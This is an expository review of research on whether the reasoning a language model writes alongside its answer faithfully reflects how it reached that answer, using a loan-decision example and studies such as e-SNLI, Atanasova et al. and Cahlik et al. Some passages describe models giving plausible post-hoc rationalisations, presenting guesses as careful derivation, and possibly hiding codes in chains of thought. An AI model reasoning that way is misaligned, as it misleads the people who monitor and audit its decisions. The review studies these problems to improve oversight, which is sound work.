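# Is Reasoning Written Together with an Answer a Faithful Account of How a Language Model Reached It?

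## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can write an answer and reasons for that answer. The text it writes as its reasons or steps is its *stated reasoning*. Researchers call stated reasoning a *chain of thought* when it comes before the answer, step by step. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to write a long chain of thought before answering. Stated reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer.

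Many people already assume that written reasoning is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the written steps being a true account of the computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. Researchers disagree about whether this is justified. Some think reasoning produced together with the answer stays closer to the model's computation than an explanation written afterwards. Others think both describe a different computation from the one the model ran, and others think the written steps are part of the computation on hard tasks. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "faithful" in different senses.

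### How a model produces text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes all the text so far (the prompt plus whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. That token joins the text and the process repeats. If x is the prompt and z1, z2, z3 and so on are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

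p(z | x) = p(z1 | x) · p(z2 | x, z1) · p(z3 | x, z1, z2) · …

The formula does not separate reasoning from answer. *CausalFlip* (2026), which presents a benchmark for causal judgement, therefore treats the two as a single sequence that the analyst divides into steps and final answer.

The network turns input text into output probabilities by computing long lists of numbers at each layer, called its *internal activations*. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations depend on the input. The network can use the activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so information can pass forward without appearing as a word. By the end of the question, the activations may already contain a good deal of information about the answer, but a reader of the output sees only the tokens.

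### Three arrangements of answer and reasoning

Suppose a bank gives a model a loan application. The applicant earns £2,400 a month, pays £1,100 a month on existing debts and lives in a particular postcode. The model must approve or refuse the loan and give a reason.

A language model could write "Refuse" and then an explanation: "Debt payments already take nearly half of the applicant's income." The explanation cannot have shaped the decision, because the model wrote it afterwards. "Refuse" is already in the text when the model writes the explanation, so the decision can shape what the model writes there.

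The model could instead write the sentence about debt payments first and then "Refuse". The sentence is then part of the input from which the network computes the decision, so it may affect that decision. But it may not, because the application is still in the prompt and the network can compute "Refuse" from the application alone.

A less familiar arrangement puts a shared reasoning sequence in front of both. The model works through the application once. From that sequence it produces the decision, and from the same sequence, separately, it produces an explanation for the customer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose a design of this kind, in which the explanation does not depend on the answer. If the two agree, they agree because they have a common source. (The experiments with such models belong to the case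 for joint generation.)

Labels for these arrangements vary, and "explain-then-predict" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses it for any system that generates an explanation first and then generates the answer from both the input and the explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use it only when the predictor sees the explanation but not the original input. A chain of thought leaves the input in view, so they classify it as "jointly-predict-and-explain". The difference matters because a predictor that can see the loan application can ignore the explanation. One that cannot see it has to use the explanation somehow, though Lyu and colleagues point out that it might use something silly, like the explanation's length.

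*Joint generation* means only that one model produces the reasoning and the answer in one process. It does not specify which depends on the other. Real outputs also mix the arrangements. A reasoning model typically writes a long trace, then an answer with a tidier explanation around it. These two accounts can conflict, as when the model guesses in the trace but presents the guess as careful derivation in the final response. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) includes a test for such conflicts.

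### Why agreement does not show dependence

Write r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability of getting a particular pair can be split up in two ways:

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r) = p(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

The middle expression looks like a model that reasons and then answers. The one on the right looks like a model that answers and then justifies. But they are equal, always, because this is just the definition of conditional probability. Suppose the bank runs the same application 100 times, with random sampling, and gets these (invented) results:

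| Stated reason | Refuse | Approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts are too high | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Income is sufficient | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A program that writes the reason first could produce this table by writing "debts are too high" in 60% of runs and refusing in 80% of those. A program that decides first could produce it by refusing in 50% of runs and citing debts in 96% of the refusals. Either way, 48% of runs contain both the debt reason and a refusal (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48), so the bank cannot tell from the table which program it has bought.

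(One trap here: for a program that reasons first, p(a | x) is an average over all the reasonings it might have written. It need not match what the same model does when a user asks it to answer straight away.)

Knowing which text was written first rules out influence from later text, but it shows only that the earlier text *could* have influenced what followed. If the bank knows that the reason came first, its 100 runs show a little more. The application was identical each time, so something in the sampled text must explain the gap between an 80% refusal rate and a 5% one. It may not be the statement about debt, since an opening word like "Unfortunately" could influence both the rest of the sentence and the decision. And people usually have one run each of many applications, rather than 100 runs of one. In that case, heavy debts make both "debts are too high" and "Refuse" likely, so the two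 will often appear together whether or not the decision depends on the sentence.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) names four possible causal structures linking the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. In a *causal chain*, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. With a *common cause*, the instruction drives both, and the reasoning does not affect the answer. In *full connection*, the instruction can affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning. In *isolation*, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer, which *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares to reciting a memorised answer to the question. Left-to-right generation has the structure of full connection, but a trained network can behave like any of the simpler structures, and a common cause is hard to detect from the output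 unless the reasoning and answer visibly contradict each other.

Both *Correlation or Causation* and *CausalFlip* describe the left-to-right dependence in a language model as correlation rather than genuine causation. This is a fair worry about what models learn. A model may link high debts to refusal because the words occur together in its training text, even if it has learned nothing about why lenders refuse. But the written words can still have an effect in a given run, because they are inputs to a computation, and an experimenter can change them and observe the result.

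### Faithful and plausible

Most of this literature starts from the definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible if people find it convincing.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. Alternatively, one could ask users which features they would have used, then give them their own answer as the explanation. They would find it very plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. The practical worry is explanations of the second kind. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation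 that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

Asking people how good the reasoning looks therefore does not measure faithfulness. If the loan model gives an odd-looking explanation, such as that it refused because of the postcode, the explanation may be wrong, or it may accurately report a bad decision process. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights show whether to trust the answer, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

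The definition doesn't specify what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare a paragraph with it, so researchers rely on assumptions. One that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this because different sorting algorithms return identical lists by different procedures, a counterexample that seems decisive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also finds the 2020 framework under-specified, and substitutes the practical principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, a property called *simulatability*. Simulatability is much easier to measure than correspondence with a hidden process, but the sorting example applies to it as well, because an observer could predict a program's output perfectly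 while being wrong about its method.

Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it is always possible to find an input where it fails. An explanation may still be faithful enough for one task but not for another. They also warn against assuming that "inherently interpretable" systems give faithful explanations. Even if a system's architecture is supposed to guarantee faithfulness, it has to pass the same tests as a system that explains its answers afterwards. Both recommendations apply to reasoning written together with an answer.

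### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Written reasoning has *explanatory faithfulness* if it reflects the process that determined the answer. *Causal faithfulness* also requires the answer to depend causally on the reasoning, so the reasoning must at least come before the answer. Researchers can test for explanatory faithfulness whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer.

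So an explanation that the loan model writes after "Refuse" cannot be causally faithful, but it is explanatorily faithful if it cites the debt ratio and the debt ratio did drive the refusal. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) suggests that where a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use roughly the factors a person would use. A model that has merely learned to write what people find plausible will then describe itself correctly by coincidence. One would not want to rely on that coincidence in the cases that matter most for oversight, where people would object to the model's real process.

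Conversely, the answer might depend heavily on the written reasoning while the words don't mean what they appear to mean. Siegel and colleagues mention two ways this could happen. A model's language could drift away from ordinary usage, or training pressure could push the model towards hidden codes (steganography). If "stable employment" in the chain of thought came to stand for certain postcodes, deleting the phrase would change the decision, but a reader would still be misled about the reason for it. This is a good reason to measure the two properties separately, even though Siegel and colleagues' definition of causal faithfulness includes both.

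### Four criteria

Barez and colleagues, including Siegel, offer a more detailed standard for chains of thought. They say faithful reasoning describes a correct *causal abstraction* of the computation, meaning a simplified model whose parts stand in the right causal relations. The text need not report every internal operation. They divide this standard into four criteria.

*Causal relevance* concerns individual steps. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. In the loan example, we could test this by changing "debt payments take nearly half of income" to "debt payments do not take nearly half of income" and checking whether the model still refuses.

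*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion must rest on the reasoning given and not on something else. In their example, a model correctly adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, to get a perimeter of 30. Then someone adds a false line to the prompt stating that the sum is 32. The model may now copy 32 into its last step and its answer without mentioning where the number came from, in which case the conclusion no longer rests on the written steps.

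*Completeness* requires the reasoning to disclose every critical causal factor. If the postcode also made the loan model more likely to refuse, an explanation that cites only debt is incomplete, even if everything in it is true. Tests that plant a hint in the prompt check for such omissions. Siegel and colleagues observe that an explanation which repeats the entire input can never omit an influence. To be informative, an explanation must also leave out what did not matter.

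*Soundness* means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic or the law. Barez and colleagues state that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four criteria jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile. Suppose the loan model miscalculates the debt ratio as 55% (it is about 46%), writes "55%", and refuses the loan because 55% is over the bank's limit. The reasoning is unsound, but it is an accurate record of what went wrong, which is what an auditor would want. It seems better to treat soundness as a virtue of the model's reasoning and leave it out of the test for whether the text reports that reasoning.

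Taken literally, the dependence criterion disqualifies every explanation written after the answer, including accurate ones. Barez and colleagues wrote their criteria for chains of thought, so this is not a mistake. But it means that two researchers can agree on all the facts about such an explanation and still disagree on whether to call it faithful.

### Two senses of "post-hoc rationalisation"

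Critics of stated reasoning often call it post-hoc rationalisation, and they use the phrase for two different situations.

One usage refers to order on the page, where the answer comes first and the text after it gives a justification. This usage is older than today's chatbots and was not always a criticism. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed software that would explain a robot's or game agent's behaviour the way a human controlling it would have. A separate network translated the agent's states and actions into English. The explanations did not need to match the agent's decision process, though they had to give some insight into what it was doing. They were meant to be easier for ordinary users to follow and to increase those users' trust in the system.

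The other situation can arise even when the reasoning is written before the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes models that determine the answer first and then produce plausible reasoning that plays no causal role. In such a case, the activations determine "Refuse" while the network is still processing the application, and the model then writes three careful paragraphs that end in "Refuse". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* lists this post-hoc reasoning among the ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and its tests alter the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

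Anyone can see when an explanation comes after the answer in the text. If the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, detecting this takes an experiment, because the output looks exactly like genuine reasoning. Both kinds of justification can still be true, since they may include the factor that determined the decision.

### The transformation gap

Even without any concealment, a model's computation would be difficult to turn into sentences. One could call what gets lost or invented in the process the *transformation gap*, though this is not an established technical term. The closest idea in the literature is the contrast Barez and colleagues draw between distributed computation and sequential verbalisation. A network handles many things in parallel, with several features sharing the same lists of numbers, while text presents one thing after another. For the loan, the network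 might combine income, debts and postcode at once through several overlapping routes, while the written reasoning describes only one route, as a sequence of steps.

Written reasoning inevitably omits some of what the network did, often harmlessly. A summary that omits the network's arithmetic but gets the main causes right would meet the causal-abstraction standard, but one that omits the postcode when the postcode affected the answer would not. Inventing a step is worse than either omission, because the text then describes something the network didn't do, such as a comparison with the bank's lending rules. This mismatch can occur in reasoning written before or after the answer. But a step written before the answer, even an invented one, becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the model may use it.

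## The view that reasoning produced with the answer is more faithful

The chance that a model will use the steps it has written is one reason to prefer reasoning produced together with the answer. The full argument has three premises:

- One set of weights produces both the answer and the reasoning, so the information that led to the answer is also available for the reasoning.
- Reasoning that comes first is already in the context when the model produces its answer, so it can influence that answer.
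- A fixed structure, such as a list of yes-or-no checks, leaves less room for invention than free prose and is easier to check.

If so, less should be lost or made up between the computation and the text. Different researchers have defended different parts of this argument. Its premises are hard to dispute, but they are too weak to support the conclusion. One set of weights can hold two unrelated procedures, a model may not use the text in its context, and a form restricts what the model writes but not how it computes the answer.

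### From two networks to one model

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who began this line of work with *e-SNLI* in 2018, trusted the single model less than the alternative design. They added human explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a program has to determine whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck", and the annotator explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

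They built two kinds of system. In *predict-and-explain*, one network encoded both sentences, a classifier chose the label from that encoding, and a decoder wrote an explanation from the encoding and the chosen label. In *explain-then-predict*, one network wrote an explanation, and a separately trained network chose the label from the explanation alone.

Predict-and-explain got 83.96% of the labels right, compared with 81.71% for the better version of explain-then-predict. But Camburu and colleagues also graded explanations from the first 100 test pairs by hand. Among the pairs labelled correctly, they judged 34.68% of predict-and-explain's explanations correct, compared with 49.8% and 64.27% for the two versions of explain-then-predict. They concluded that explain-then-predict can be trusted more to get its correct labels for the right reasons.

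The grades are weak support for this. The researchers chose the joint system's settings for label accuracy but the other systems' settings for explanation quality, and the best explain-then-predict system also had an attention mechanism that the joint system lacked. More importantly, the grades measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) raised a better objection in *NILE*, which is that a network must work out the right label before it can explain it. Explanations of the three labels also tend to follow different templates, so the second network may only need to recognise the template. Camburu and colleagues had found that a network could recover the label from the explanation alone 96.83% of the time. The explanation may therefore pass on a label that the first network has already chosen, which would make it a post-hoc rationalisation even though it comes before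 the answer.

Kumar and Talukdar proposed writing one explanation for every possible label and having a second network choose between them. They saw that this network could also exploit the template, so they trained it to score the right explanation above others of the same form from different sentence pairs.

### Why pipelines struggle on reasoning tasks

Researchers call a two-stage system like explain-then-predict a *pipeline*. It is attractive because the second stage has to use the explanation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argued that pipelines work badly on tasks that need common sense. They tested T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on the sentence pairs and on multiple-choice questions such as "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options were "have fun",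 "tasty" and "indigestion".

One problem was the quality of the explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a network to pick the answer from human-written explanations, then tested it on explanations from different sources. It picked the right answer this often (in %):

| Source of explanations | Sentence pairs | Questions with 3 options | Questions with 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
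| Single model producing answer and explanation | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| First stage of a pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

The other problem was that even good explanations leave things out. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense to someone who has read the question, but the second stage of a pipeline receives only this sentence and the options. When Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the network the question, its accuracy with human explanations rose from 68.63% to 80.84% on the five-option questions. On the sentence pairs, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, accuracy rose by only about one point.

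Hiding the question from the second stage forces it to use the explanation but lowers accuracy. Accuracy recovers if the second stage also sees the question. But as Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, the input can then affect the answer without going through the explanation.

The single model's advantage in the table may just come from the order of its output. The T5 model wrote its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could repeat the answer. For the hamburger question, it answered "have fun" and then explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) calls this leaking the label. It recommends separating the explanations that give away the answer from those that don't, measuring how much each group helps an observer, and averaging the two results.

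Kunz and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of shared weights. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to both classify and write explanations. Neither saw the label when writing. A classifier that received the question plus an explanation did about equally well with either model's explanations (46.0% and 46.8% on commonsense questions, 86.6% and 86.3% on sentence pairs). Human raters found a valid line of reasoning in 28.5% of the explanation-only model's commonsense explanations and 10.7% of the joint model's. These results suggest that the advantage Wiegreffe and colleagues found came from seeing the label rather than from sharing weights, although the two studies used different models and explanation data.

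Models normally wrote the answer first. *FRAME* (2022) and Sun both describe "self-rationalising" models as producing the label and then the explanation. Much of the older evidence for joint generation is therefore about explanations that could not have influenced the answer.

### Two tests of association

Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that a single large model trained to both answer and explain might learn to do each well without drawing on shared information, so its explanations could be unfaithful. They devised two tests to check whether a model had done this.

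*Robustness equivalence* asks whether the answer and the explanation withstand the same amount of damage to the input. The researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words, and increased it in steps. They counted how many answers changed, and scored the explanations by how much they helped a separate network find the correct answer:

explanation quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

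If noise had ruined the explanations and left the answers intact, or the reverse, the two could not have been closely connected in the model. But on the three-option questions both held up to a noise variance of 15 and both broke down at about 20, where the explanation for the hamburger question became "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results. (The explanations started from a low level: without any noise, they made the separate network between 0.86 and 6.21 percentage points *less* accurate, depending on the dataset.)

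*Feature importance agreement* asks whether the same input words matter to both outputs. Let s_k be the score the model gives to the k-th token of its output, and x_i the list of numbers representing input word i. The importance of that word is the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly s_k responds to a tiny change in x_i, added up over the output tokens:

importance for the answer = Σ |∂s_k / ∂x_i|, over the tokens k of the answer

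importance for the explanation = Σ |∂s_k / ∂x_i|, over the tokens k of the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to either the answer or the explanation, retrained the model on the masked data, and measured how well it produced the other. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation reduced answer accuracy more than masking random words did, though less than masking the words that mattered to the answer. Masking the words that mattered to the answer also damaged the explanations more than random masking did.

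They describe passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, which seems right. Failing would have been strong evidence against faithfulness, because an explanation that responds to different inputs from the answer can hardly describe how the answer came about. Passing is weaker evidence, since enough noise will spoil anything computed from the input, and any sensible remark about the hamburger question depends on the words "hamburger" and "friends". Neither test measures whether the explanation identifies the factors that mattered. If a postcode affects both a bank's loan decision and the wording of its explanation, the loan model could pass both tests without ever mentioning the postcode.

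### Do shared weights mean shared reasons?

A more direct approach is to give joint and separate models the same faithfulness test. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this with T5 in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They varied whether one model or two produced the prediction and the explanation, and whether the explainer received a label to explain.

In their first test, a program inserted words into the input until the prediction changed, and then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of the inserted words. In one case, changing "a tall person in a suit" to "a tall person in a blue suit" changed the prediction, but the explanation talked only about the person being tall. The table gives the percentage of changed predictions whose explanations omitted the inserted words, so lower is better:

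| Task | Explainer receives a label? | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | No | 53.29 | 58.27 |
| Sentence pairs | Yes | 48.63 | 55.03 |
| Commonsense questions | No | 85.26 | 87.54 |
| Commonsense questions | Yes | 85.58 | 81.77 |
| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense | No | 78.89 | 77.42 |
| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense | Yes | 73.84 | 83.98 |

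The single model did better in four of the six comparisons. The second test built a new input out of the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. The single model did slightly better on sentence pairs but much worse at spotting the sentence that defies common sense. On that task, 36.9% of its explanations failed without a label and 40.3% with one, compared with 22.7% and 28.5% for two models. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking across datasets and tests. This counts equally against the expectation they attribute to the 2018 paper, that separate models explaining first would be more faithful, and the idea that sharing weights makes an explanation faithful.

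A model can also write explanations that do little to support its own answer. In 2025 Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, had language models judge whether hotel and product reviews were genuine, and then had the same models explain their judgements. They measured how far an explanation e shifts the odds towards the model's answer a to question q, and away from the opposite answer ¬a:

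consistency = log [p(a | q, e) / p(¬a | q, e)] − log [p(a | q) / p(¬a | q)]

By this measure, 62% to 86% of the explanations were inconsistent with the answer, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, GPT-4 listed heavy use of positive language both as a reason to think a review was genuine and as a reason to think it was fake.

Zhao and Daumé go a bit too far in inferring that inconsistent explanations are unfaithful. An accurate explanation may repeat evidence that the model has already taken from the review, and then the odds need not change. But if producing an answer and its explanation with the same weights reliably gave them the same reasons, we would expect the explanations to favour the model's own answer more often than they do.

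Perhaps the explainer needs a closer connection to the computation. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) compared an explainer that received a classifier's internal representation directly with one that received only text, including the classifier's predicted probabilities. Explanations from the first were closer in meaning to human ones (53.4 versus 51.0) but had less word overlap with them (24.0 versus 24.5). Both differences are small. The paper presents these scores as evidence about faithfulness, but similarity to human explanations is closer to a measure of plausibility.

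### One reasoning sequence for both outputs

None of these single models wrote its reasoning first and then used it for the answer. The design by Cahlik and colleagues, in which an answer and an explanation both draw on one earlier reasoning sequence, does put reasoning in the context. Let H be the conversation so far, and let a dot mean joining pieces of text together. The model produces the reasoning R, the answer A and the explanation E as follows:

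R = LLM(H)

A = LLM(H · R · "ANSWER")

E = LLM(H · R · "EXPLAIN")

Neither the answer nor the explanation is in the input when the model generates the other, so the model cannot fit its explanation to an answer it has already written separately.

To test the design, Cahlik and colleagues trained language models to imitate simple classifiers whose correct steps they knew. They used three tasks:

- *Logistic regression.* The input x is a list of eight numbers. The classifier multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise (in symbols, 1 if wᵀx > 0).
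- *Decision tree.* The input is two numbers, and the classifier compares them with a series of thresholds, up to seven levels deep, before reaching a class of 0 or 1.
- *Mortgage decisions.* The input is a real mortgage application, and an invented decision tree checks things like income, age and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

The reasoning sequences were very short. For one mortgage application, the whole sequence was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits give the results of four checks, and the last means that the bank issues the mortgage. The explanation describes the same checks in sentences.

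The researchers fine-tuned five models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo, Mistral 7B, Zephyr SFT and Phi-4) on 2,000 inputs for each task and tested them on 200. They then measured how often the answer and the explanation ended in the same class. These are the agreement rates when one model learned both outputs, with ranges across the five models:

| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
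| Logistic regression | 0.470–0.630 | close to 1 |
| Decision tree | 0.435–0.505 | 0.995–1.000 |
| Mortgage decisions | 0.820–0.875 | 1.000 |

This agreement came from adding the reasoning sequence, not from joint training. On the decision tree, none of the five jointly trained models had a higher agreement rate than a pair of separately trained models. On logistic regression, Mistral 7B's agreement rate was 0.835 with separate training and 0.555 with joint training. These results favor having reasoning in the context over relying on shared weights.

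The results without reasoning also show that a correct explanation can mislead. On the decision tree, the model had to answer immediately and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. But at least 97.5% of its explanations reached the right class, because it worked through the tree as it wrote them. A user would often have received a wrong answer and, on request, a correct derivation of the right one.

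With reasoning, the explanations on this task got worse, falling to between 71.5% and 87.5% correct, because they repeated the mistakes in the reasoning. The answers improved to almost exactly the same accuracy and contained the same mistakes. This agreement is an improvement for someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did. With Llama 3 8B, the researchers also compared the individual decisions in the reasoning with those in the explanation, and the decisions matched at all seven levels of the tree.

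Agreement could occur even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, so the more important evidence is an intervention that Cahlik and colleagues describe briefly in their discussion. They randomly flipped decisions in the reasoning sequences of Llama 3 8B, including final classes, and almost all of the changes carried over into the answers and explanations. They give no figures and tested only one of the five models this way.

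Another problem is that the reasoning sequence already contains the final class. Given "1,0,0,0,1", the model could copy the last digit into its answer and the first four into its explanation. The two would always agree, and flipping any digit would change one of them, but the answer would not depend on the four checks. Ruling this out would require flipping only the first four digits and seeing whether the answer changes, and Cahlik and colleagues don't report that result separately.

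The same question then applies to how the model chose the last digit of the reasoning. The increase in accuracy is some evidence that the earlier digits helped. On the decision tree task, the models answered at chance level until they wrote the intermediate decisions first. But they had learned those decisions from correct examples, on tasks with a known procedure. Nobody can supply the true steps behind a general-purpose model's judgement of an ordinary question, so it is unclear how far these results apply to such judgements.

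In their survey of earlier work, Zhao and Daumé object that most methods that explain and predict jointly do not ensure faithfulness, because the model may predict without using the explanation. They do not test whether this happens. The objection seems unlikely to apply to the models that Cahlik and colleagues trained, which readily copied from their reasoning. It is more worrying for an ordinary chain of thought, where the model has had no such training and still has access to the question.

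Showing that a model uses its reasoning would not be enough to show that the reasoning is faithful. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* selects cases where the chain of thought appears to contribute to the answer, but cautions that the model may be using other processes that the text does not capture.

### What a fixed structure adds

The digit sequences are an extreme case of fixed structure. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a more readable structure on medical and financial records. They trained a decision tree on each dataset and took the path it followed for each record, such as "glucose above 127.5, body mass index above 29.95". They gave GPT-4.1 the record, the correct label and the path, and it wrote a step-by-step explanation that followed the path. They then trained a small language model on these explanations to write its own reasoning before its answer.

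The structure did make the reasoning easier to check, because each step names a feature, a value and a comparison that a reader can verify against the record. Across five datasets, Yi and colleagues found that no step mentioned a non-existent feature or gave a wrong value, and that fewer than 2% of steps contained a false comparison.

They also tested whether the prediction depended on the features mentioned in the reasoning. They replaced up to four of these features with "unknown" in the input and had the model reason and predict again. Accuracy dropped sharply, but hiding features that the reasoning had not mentioned made little difference. For comparison, they trained another model on explanations that GPT-4.1 had written without a decision path. On records of patients tested for Alzheimer's disease, hiding the features this model mentioned barely affected its accuracy, and sometimes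 affected it less than hiding features the model had not mentioned.

This is the best evidence here that structure helps, but part of the contrast probably comes from how many features each kind of reasoning mentions. The unstructured reasoning mentioned 14 of the 25 features on average, so hiding four removed less than a third of those mentioned. A decision-tree path in this study has at most seven checks, so hiding four features can remove most or all of what the reasoning mentions. The test also changed the patient's record and had the model write new reasoning. It shows that the prediction depends on the features named in the reasoning, but that would also be true if the model predicted directly from the record and its reasoning only listed the features it used.

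One of the paper's examples shows how loosely the steps can constrain the answer. For one patient, the decision tree made five checks, on glucose, body mass index (twice), family history and blood pressure, and concluded "non-diabetic". The language model wrote out the same five checks with the same results but concluded "diabetic", which was correct. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the model's medical knowledge, and they may be right. If so, the structure determined which checks the model wrote down, but the checks alone did not determine its answer. In some stricter designs, a separate program computes the answer from the written reasoning, so the model cannot depart from that reasoning at the final step.

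How much of a model's computation its written reasoning fails to capture seems to vary from one output to the next, even when that reasoning is in the context. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how information develops through a model's layers with how it develops in the chain of thought the model writes while working towards an answer. The two followed more similar trends in faithful chains of thought than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that such text may describe a valid way to reach the solution even when the model reached it differently.

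## The view that written reasoning does not explain the computation

If a text can describe a valid route that the model never took, readers need reason to believe it describes the one the model took. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not provide that reason by itself. Their position paper calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They still want people to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but to test them against the model before treating them as explanations.

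Sarkar (2024) makes a stronger claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. He points out that a model explaining its answer is only predicting more words. If it has no access to how it computed the answer, its explanation cannot reflect that process. He applies this argument even when the model generates the answer and explanation together. Given "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer.", a model may answer better because the prompt asks for an explanation, but he thinks the explanation is still ungrounded.

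That argument depends on its "if". A language model can't inspect its own weights, but while it writes an explanation it can use activations from earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer. So some of the relevant information is available, and whether the model uses it is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues make a better argument because it starts from how these networks compute.

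### One story about many routes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks in which many components work on the same token at the same time. For 24 ÷ 3, a model might write out a long division step by step, but Barez and colleagues suggest that internally it might simultaneously recognise a memorised fact, place the numbers in the eight times table and compute the quotient.

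They conclude that a single narrative captures at most one of these pathways. This is slightly too strong, since a model could write "I remember this one, and 3 × 8 = 24 confirms it", which mentions two. But a readable text can cover only some of the pathways, and models often write one concise, plausible account even when other pathways significantly affected the answer.

Their most direct evidence comes from *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Llama-2 7B, a fairly small model, puzzles about made-up creatures so that it could not answer from memory. One puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. They split the model's written solution into ten small tasks and traced which *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) supplied the next word in each.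 Several heads supplied the same word at once, some taking it from the question, others from the worked examples in the prompt, and others from the reasoning the model had already written.

Barez and colleagues cite this paper for the argument that a chain of thought is a selective and often lossy projection of the computation. Its main text does not make that argument, and its findings are more favourable to written reasoning than the citation suggests. The model could copy facts from the question, but to draw an inference, such as "Max is a tumpus", it relied on attention heads that read its own earlier steps. Some of its parallel routes therefore depended on the written text. The study covers one model and one rigid template, and it leaves out the layers that mainly store facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such research, similarly describes step-by-step reasoning alongside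 parallel shortcuts and occasional after-the-fact rationalisation.

When a model reaches an answer by parallel routes, one route can also make up for the loss of another. A model working out √144 might use the memorized fact that 12 × 12 = 144, a procedure for square roots, and similar problems from its training, all at once. Barez and colleagues give an example in which deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the chain of thought leaves the model's answer of 12 unchanged. They infer that the line had little causal effect, and they connect the result to the "Hydra effect", in which one part of a network takes over when researchers disable another.

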